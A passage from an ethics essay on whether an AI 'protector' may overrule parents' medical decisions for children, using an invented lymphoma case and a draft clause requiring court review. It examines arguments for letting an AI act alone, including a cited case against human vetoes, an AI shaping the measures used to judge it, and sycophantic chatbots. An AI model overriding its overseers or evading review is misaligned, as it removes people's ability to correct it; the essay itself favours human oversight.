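Allen and colleagues also think that repeatedly asking a competent teenager to reconsider her refusal of treatment would probably amount to coercion. A doctor who disagrees with her will explain why, but the appointment eventually ends, whereas a chatbot could raise the subject every day until she gave in. Parents can be worn down too. A mother who has heard the case for chemotherapy forty times may agree only to make the arguing stop, which is a good reason to limit how often the AI protector may argue with anyone.

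A chatbot may also agree too readily with whoever is using it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. J.F.'s chatbots allegedly took his side against his parents over almost everything. A chatbot with the same habit might agree both with a mother who refuses chemotherapy for her son and with the oncologist who thinks she is wrong.

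A hospital could check for this before letting families use a chatbot. It could write new cases like Colin Newmark's, so that the model could not repeat a ruling from its training data, and ask about each one as the parent, the doctor and then the child. It could also change the parents' reason from religion to fear of side effects while keeping the medical facts the same. If the model's answer on whether the parents may refuse treatment depended on who was asking, the hospital should not let it advise any of them on that question.

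## Whether the AI itself should hold the power to overrule a parent

Deciding when somebody should overrule a parent doesn't settle who may do it. A nurse may be certain, and right, that a child needs chemotherapy, but she can't order it against the parents' will. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing more than other people makes someone their boss. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, but required that they receive warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it.

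An AI protector might be excellent at recognising when a child needs rescue and still have no right to rescue her by force. Its knowledge and abilities both affect whether it should have that right.

### What superior knowledge changes

If an AI knows more than parents do, that weakens only one of the four arguments for letting parents decide, which is that they know best. A mother may still know better than the AI how her daughter copes with needles, but this knowledge helps decide how to give chemotherapy, not whether to give it.

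The argument from family life is as strong as before. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, adds that parents and children stay close partly by taking turns, so parents must sometimes choose an outing they enjoy over one that would be slightly better for the child. An AI that corrected every such choice might damage the relationship even if it were right about each outing.

The arguments from diversity and from parents' rights also still hold, since neither depends on what parents know. Gheaus (2017), in *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered*, discusses Liam Shields's view that adequate parents usually keep the right to raise their child even if someone better is willing to take over. Gheaus replies that the right to raise a child should depend on the child's interests. In a later paper, she argues that parents should not have the power to refuse vaccines.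 More medical knowledge would not settle her disagreement with Shields about whose interests count.

Knowledge could still give an AI some authority, on a view that Rost takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Nearly all parents have reason to keep their children alive, so an AI whose medical orders reliably helped them do so would have some claim to their obedience. Parents would need to be able to check the AI's record, but not to understand its reasoning.

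People can count how many children survive a particular cancer, but it is much harder to check whether a girl the AI sent to a different school became a happier adult, because nobody can see how she would have turned out otherwise. Rost adds that a very capable AI could shape the measures people use to judge it. Raz's test therefore supports an AI's authority over curable diseases much more than over upbringing. The test won't persuade the Jehovah's Witness parents, who believe that protecting their daughter's soul matters more.

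### What superior power changes

Child protection workers sometimes act early because they can't be there later. A caseworker who leaves on Friday won't be in the kitchen on Sunday when a father loses his temper. An AI protector might be able to step in at that moment, so it could wait. In general, it should intervene as late as it safely can, because the parents may change their minds, the danger may pass, and its evidence will improve.

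To keep a child safe, the AI protector may need to overrule the parents well before its last chance to do so. Suppose that waiting a week gives the parents of a sick child a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to treatment. If the delay adds one in 10,000 to the child's risk of death, one child would die for every 3,000 families the AI protector did not have to overrule. Many people would accept that, since one in 10,000 is about the risk parents take in a year of driving. If the delay adds one in 100, one child would die for every 30 families, which is far too many.

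Late rescue also works badly when harm builds up slowly. Maicy, the girl in Idaho with the untreated tumour, needed help years before she was close to death. Late rescue also depends on the AI working when a child needs it. Rost warns that a single powerful AI creates a single point of failure. If parents had come to rely on last-minute rescues, a one-day breakdown could endanger thousands of children.

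A more powerful AI protector could also intervene more mildly, for example by arranging for a nurse to give a child a drug at home with the mother in the room. But mild interventions take so little effort that they could easily be used over minor matters. An AI that could lock the cupboard might overrule a parent about breakfast cereal, which a state won't do if it has to send two police officers and a caseworker.

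The AI protector also has to know when the right moment to act has come, and in an ordinary home that could require constant watching, which would harm family life. When a child has been diagnosed with cancer, though, her doctors can tell from scans and blood tests how long they can wait, so nobody has to watch her at home. The AI protector should use late rescue when it already has a warning like this, and otherwise accept that it will miss some dangers.

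### Whether a friendly AI would still dominate us

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to an AI protector even if it always chose the right moment and the mildest means. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out his argument, which rests on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Under Pettit's definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices "with impunity and at will", even if he never does. Similarly, a horse isn't free when its rider lets it wander, because the rider still holds the reins.

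Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that wishes us well. It might ask what we want and then do it, but we would be free only for as long as it chose. We probably couldn't overthrow it the way citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening to them. Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye as equals. We couldn't look at a superintelligence as an equal, and would be more like the pets of a kind owner. He concludes that we shouldn't want even a friendly superintelligence to exist. A mother living under an AI protector could make the same complaint, because her decisions about her son would stand only as long as the AI allowed them.

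Luck replies that this argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in our lives whenever he liked, and we could not remove him. Anyone who would still want such a God to exist must reject some part of Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests that we should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as possible while something can still stop us when that is right. It would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. If a decadent humanity set out to destroy alien civilisations before they could become a threat, Luck thinks it would be better to have an AI that could stop us.

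Protecting the child in the cigarette example does not require a power that nobody controls, because police can already stop that parent, and they answer to courts and voters. The alien example makes a stronger case for such a power because the people who would control the AI are the ones doing wrong. Something similar has happened in Idaho, where sheriff's deputies left the home of Malachi's parents because the law allowed what the parents had done. If Idaho's legislators had controlled an AI protector, it might have had to leave too.

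But Luck's answer works only if the AI interferes for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would. The argument defines God as good, but an AI trained by a company may not be. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's built-in rules coerce people, the main coercer is whoever wrote them. When the AI protector overrules a mother, she may really be obeying a few company employees whom she can't vote out.

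### Whether a child gains from a second power

Children differ from adults because somebody already has great power over them. Brooks's *Republican Children* asks whether parental authority makes children unfree. Gheaus thinks parents do dominate their children, because they can act against a child's interests and get away with it. Parents decide where a child lives and whom she sees, and they can dismiss a nanny she loves. Gheaus doubts that anyone could remove this power completely without destroying the closeness children need. She would reduce it by giving every child other reliable carers whom the parents can't shut out, such as day-care staff or a non-religious godparent, so that a child whose parents failed her could turn to someone else.

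An AI protector could help in the same way if children could call on it themselves. But Gheaus's plan works because no carer can exclude the others. If an AI could overrule the parents, the godparent and the school, and nobody could overrule the AI, it would replace the parents' monopoly with its own. Parents also lose most of their power when the child turns eighteen. The AI protector would promise to leave her free after that, but on Sparrow's view she would still live under something that could break its promise.

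Luck cites Gheaus as evidence that some domination is acceptable. But Gheaus accepts it mainly because children need intimacy with the people who raise them, and parents can't provide that under constant supervision. An AI protector doesn't need unchecked power for the sake of intimacy, so children benefit from the AI's additional power over them only if somebody else can check it.

### If the AI may act alone

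The invented case of Nina, a nine-year-old with lymphoma, shows how much it matters who holds the power to overrule parents. Chemotherapy would give her a 90 per cent chance of living, and without it she will almost certainly die. Waiting two weeks would barely affect her chances, but each week after that would lower them by about two percentage points. Her parents think the drugs are poison and trust a strict diet instead. Nina is afraid of losing her hair, but she wants to live. Nearly any harm threshold would allow somebody to overrule her parents.

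The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because the blogger expects them to become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The essay is mainly about the long-term future, not families. Bentham's Bulldog also says that before people hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at moral philosophy, can revise their values for good reasons, and have already done well with smaller decisions.

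Bentham's Bulldog thinks that once AIs meet these conditions, a human veto would do more harm than good, like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people would tend to veto the moral corrections they most need, since they have already made the ones they don't mind. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes a worldview for AI systems, also gives an AI some room to act for children. The AI it describes respects a competent person's refusal of life-saving help, but acts on its own values when someone is too young to decide.

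Under this arrangement, the AI protector reads Nina's scans on the first day and explains them to her parents. Over the next two weeks, it answers their questions, suggests another oncologist and talks to Nina about her fears. On day fourteen her parents still refuse, so the AI takes her to hospital and the chemotherapy begins. She keeps her 90 per cent chance without anyone going to court. But if the laboratory has mixed up her sample with another child's, no outsider has to check, and her parents can complain only to the AI that overruled them.

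The comparison with chess is partly sound. Suppose the AI protector orders treatment in 1,000 cases like Nina's and is right in 980 of them. A judge who reviews every order wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the right ones and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. The judge would leave 49 sick children untreated and save 16 other children from needless chemotherapy. If the AI were right in only 800 cases, the judge would block 40 good orders and catch 160 bad ones. Human review would therefore lead to more deaths if the AI were accurate enough. But without review, people might not notice if its accuracy fell from 98 to 80 per cent.

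Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, whereas the dispute over Colin Newmark's treatment was partly about values. Bentham's Bulldog hopes AIs will become better than people at moral questions too, but parents could not check this as easily as survival rates. In practice, a rule that lets the AI act alone when it is right would let it act alone whenever it thinks it is right. Even Bentham's Bulldog wants people to decide in consultation with AI for a time, and wants an early handover to be reversible.

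### If the AI may only inform

Some guidelines for AI are more cautious. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists rules for Anthropic's Claude that include "Avoiding drastic unilateral actions, preferring more conservative options where possible". *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have agreed to from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets their goals for them. Helping Nina's parents find a doctor they trust would be guidance, while treating Nina against their will would be imposition. But this distinction works best for people who can authorise an AI to help them. Nina is too young to do that, and her parents' wishes are not hers.

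If the AI protector may only inform others, the first week goes as before. On day seven, it sends its evidence to the hospital and the child protection agency. An oncologist who has not seen the AI's forecast examines Nina and orders a new biopsy. On day twelve, a judge hears the oncologist, the parents and Nina, and orders chemotherapy, which starts two days later. Nina has lost almost nothing by waiting, and if her original sample had been mixed up, the new biopsy would probably have revealed it.

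But the agency might decline to act, as the Ontario agency did in J.J.'s case, or the judge might side with the parents. The AI protector could then support an appeal and keep trying to persuade the parents, within limits. If these efforts failed, Nina would die even though the AI had known for months how to save her.

Rost also questions whether advice and authority can remain separate when the adviser is far more capable than the judge. A judge who has seen the AI protector be right in hundreds of cancer cases may hardly dare to rule against it, and the hearing could become a formality. Several safeguards could fail together, because people who can't evaluate the AI's work can't question it properly or tell when to correct it.

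This is less of a problem for Nina, because human pathologists can look at her cells. The problem would be much worse if the AI protector predicted, for reasons no doctor could follow, that a healthy child would fall ill in ten years. A judge should not overrule parents on a forecast that nobody can check, even though some of those forecasts would come true.

### If the AI may act in an emergency

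Doctors and child protection officers already have limited emergency powers. In many countries, a doctor may treat a dying child when there is no time to get consent, and an officer may remove a child from immediate danger and go to court afterwards. An AI protector could have the same kind of power, if people reviewed its actions soon afterwards.

At first Nina's illness is not an emergency, because a court has time to hear her case, so the AI protector can only inform people, as before. But on day ten the tumour presses on her windpipe, and her parents will not call an ambulance. The AI protector sends one, and the doctors do what they must to keep her breathing. The court moves the hearing to the next day, and the doctors do not start the full course of chemotherapy, since that can wait until then. If the judge rules for her parents, the AI protector has to accept the ruling.

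Court review works much better for some treatments than for others. Chemotherapy takes months, so a judge who hears the case on the second day still controls nearly all of the treatment. A transfusion may be over before any court meets, and no judge can reverse what the Jehovah's Witness parents believe it did to their daughter. If there are even a few minutes to spare, the AI protector should try to reach a judge by phone before authorising a transfusion.

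Emergency powers also tend to grow. During the twentieth century, many governments extended them well beyond their original limits. Rost recalls that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in a crisis, for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could make him suffer if he didn't, and people might have no such power over an AI.

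An AI protector's authority over families could also expand in ways that Rost's analysis suggests. Legislators impressed by its record with cancer might extend its authority to asthma and then diet, so its limits should be hard to change. During a measles epidemic, it might vaccinate children without permission and win approval afterwards, so people should write the rules for epidemics in advance. The boundary between medicine and upbringing is also vague, since sleep and friendships affect a child's health, and someone other than the AI should decide where it lies.

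The emergency arrangement is still the best of the three for now. It can save a child who would die before a judge could act, and it leaves people the decisions they have time to make. Its drawback is that a judge will sometimes wrongly send a child home.

### A model clause

The following clause, which nobody has adopted, illustrates what a compact between people and an AI protector might say. Its provisions for human override and regular renewal follow Rost's description of a limited AI authority.

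1. Threshold: The AI may overrule a parent only if a child faces a significant risk of death or serious, lasting harm, and waiting for a court would lose the chance to prevent it.
2. Evidence: The AI must have strong evidence of the danger to this particular child. Before acting, it must record that evidence in a form that an independent expert can check.
3. Mildest means: The AI must use the mildest action that will keep the child safe until a court can decide. It may not punish the parents.
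4. The child's hearing: As far as her age and the time allow, the AI must explain the situation to the child, ask her privately what she wants, and give the court her answer in her own words.
5. Appeal: A human court must hear the parents and the child within 48 hours, with help from an expert who does not rely on the AI. If the court rules against the AI, it must stop and undo whatever it can.
6. Expiry: The AI's action ends when the emergency does, and after 14 days at the latest unless the court extends it. This clause expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

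The six-year-old who is losing blood after a road accident is an easy case because she could die within the hour and any doctor can check the measurements. If the hospital can reach a judge in time, the clause gives the AI protector no power to overrule her parents. If it can't, the AI may authorise a transfusion, provided no bloodless treatment would work, but must leave the rest of her care to her parents. If she is awake, the AI explains what is happening and asks what she wants, though a refusal at her age would not be decisive. Two days later, the court can't undo the transfusion, but it can rule that the AI acted wrongly, and legislators can tighten the clause.

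The case of the thirteen-year-old who wants to go to his initiation rite is much harder. Suppose the AI protector learns the night before he leaves that one in 200 boys has died at this elder's rite. It is unclear whether that risk is significant under the clause. It is 50 times the yearly risk of dying on the road, but only a tenth of the 5 per cent that Nair and colleagues suggested parents might be free to accept. A court might also doubt that evidence about other boys shows enough about this one.

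Keeping him at home until the court meets could effectively decide the matter, because his friends would leave without him and he might miss the rite even if the judge ruled for his parents two days later. A milder option is to let him go with a medical team nearby, if the elder agrees to send any boy who falls ill to the team at once. That might lower the risk enough that the clause would no longer apply.

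If the elder refuses, the AI protector has to decide that night what "significant" means. Keeping the boy at home would be safer, and he could still go next year. But someone else who read the clause carefully could let him leave. The drafters could prevent this disagreement by defining "significant" with a number. The people who will live under the clause should choose that number, not the AI.
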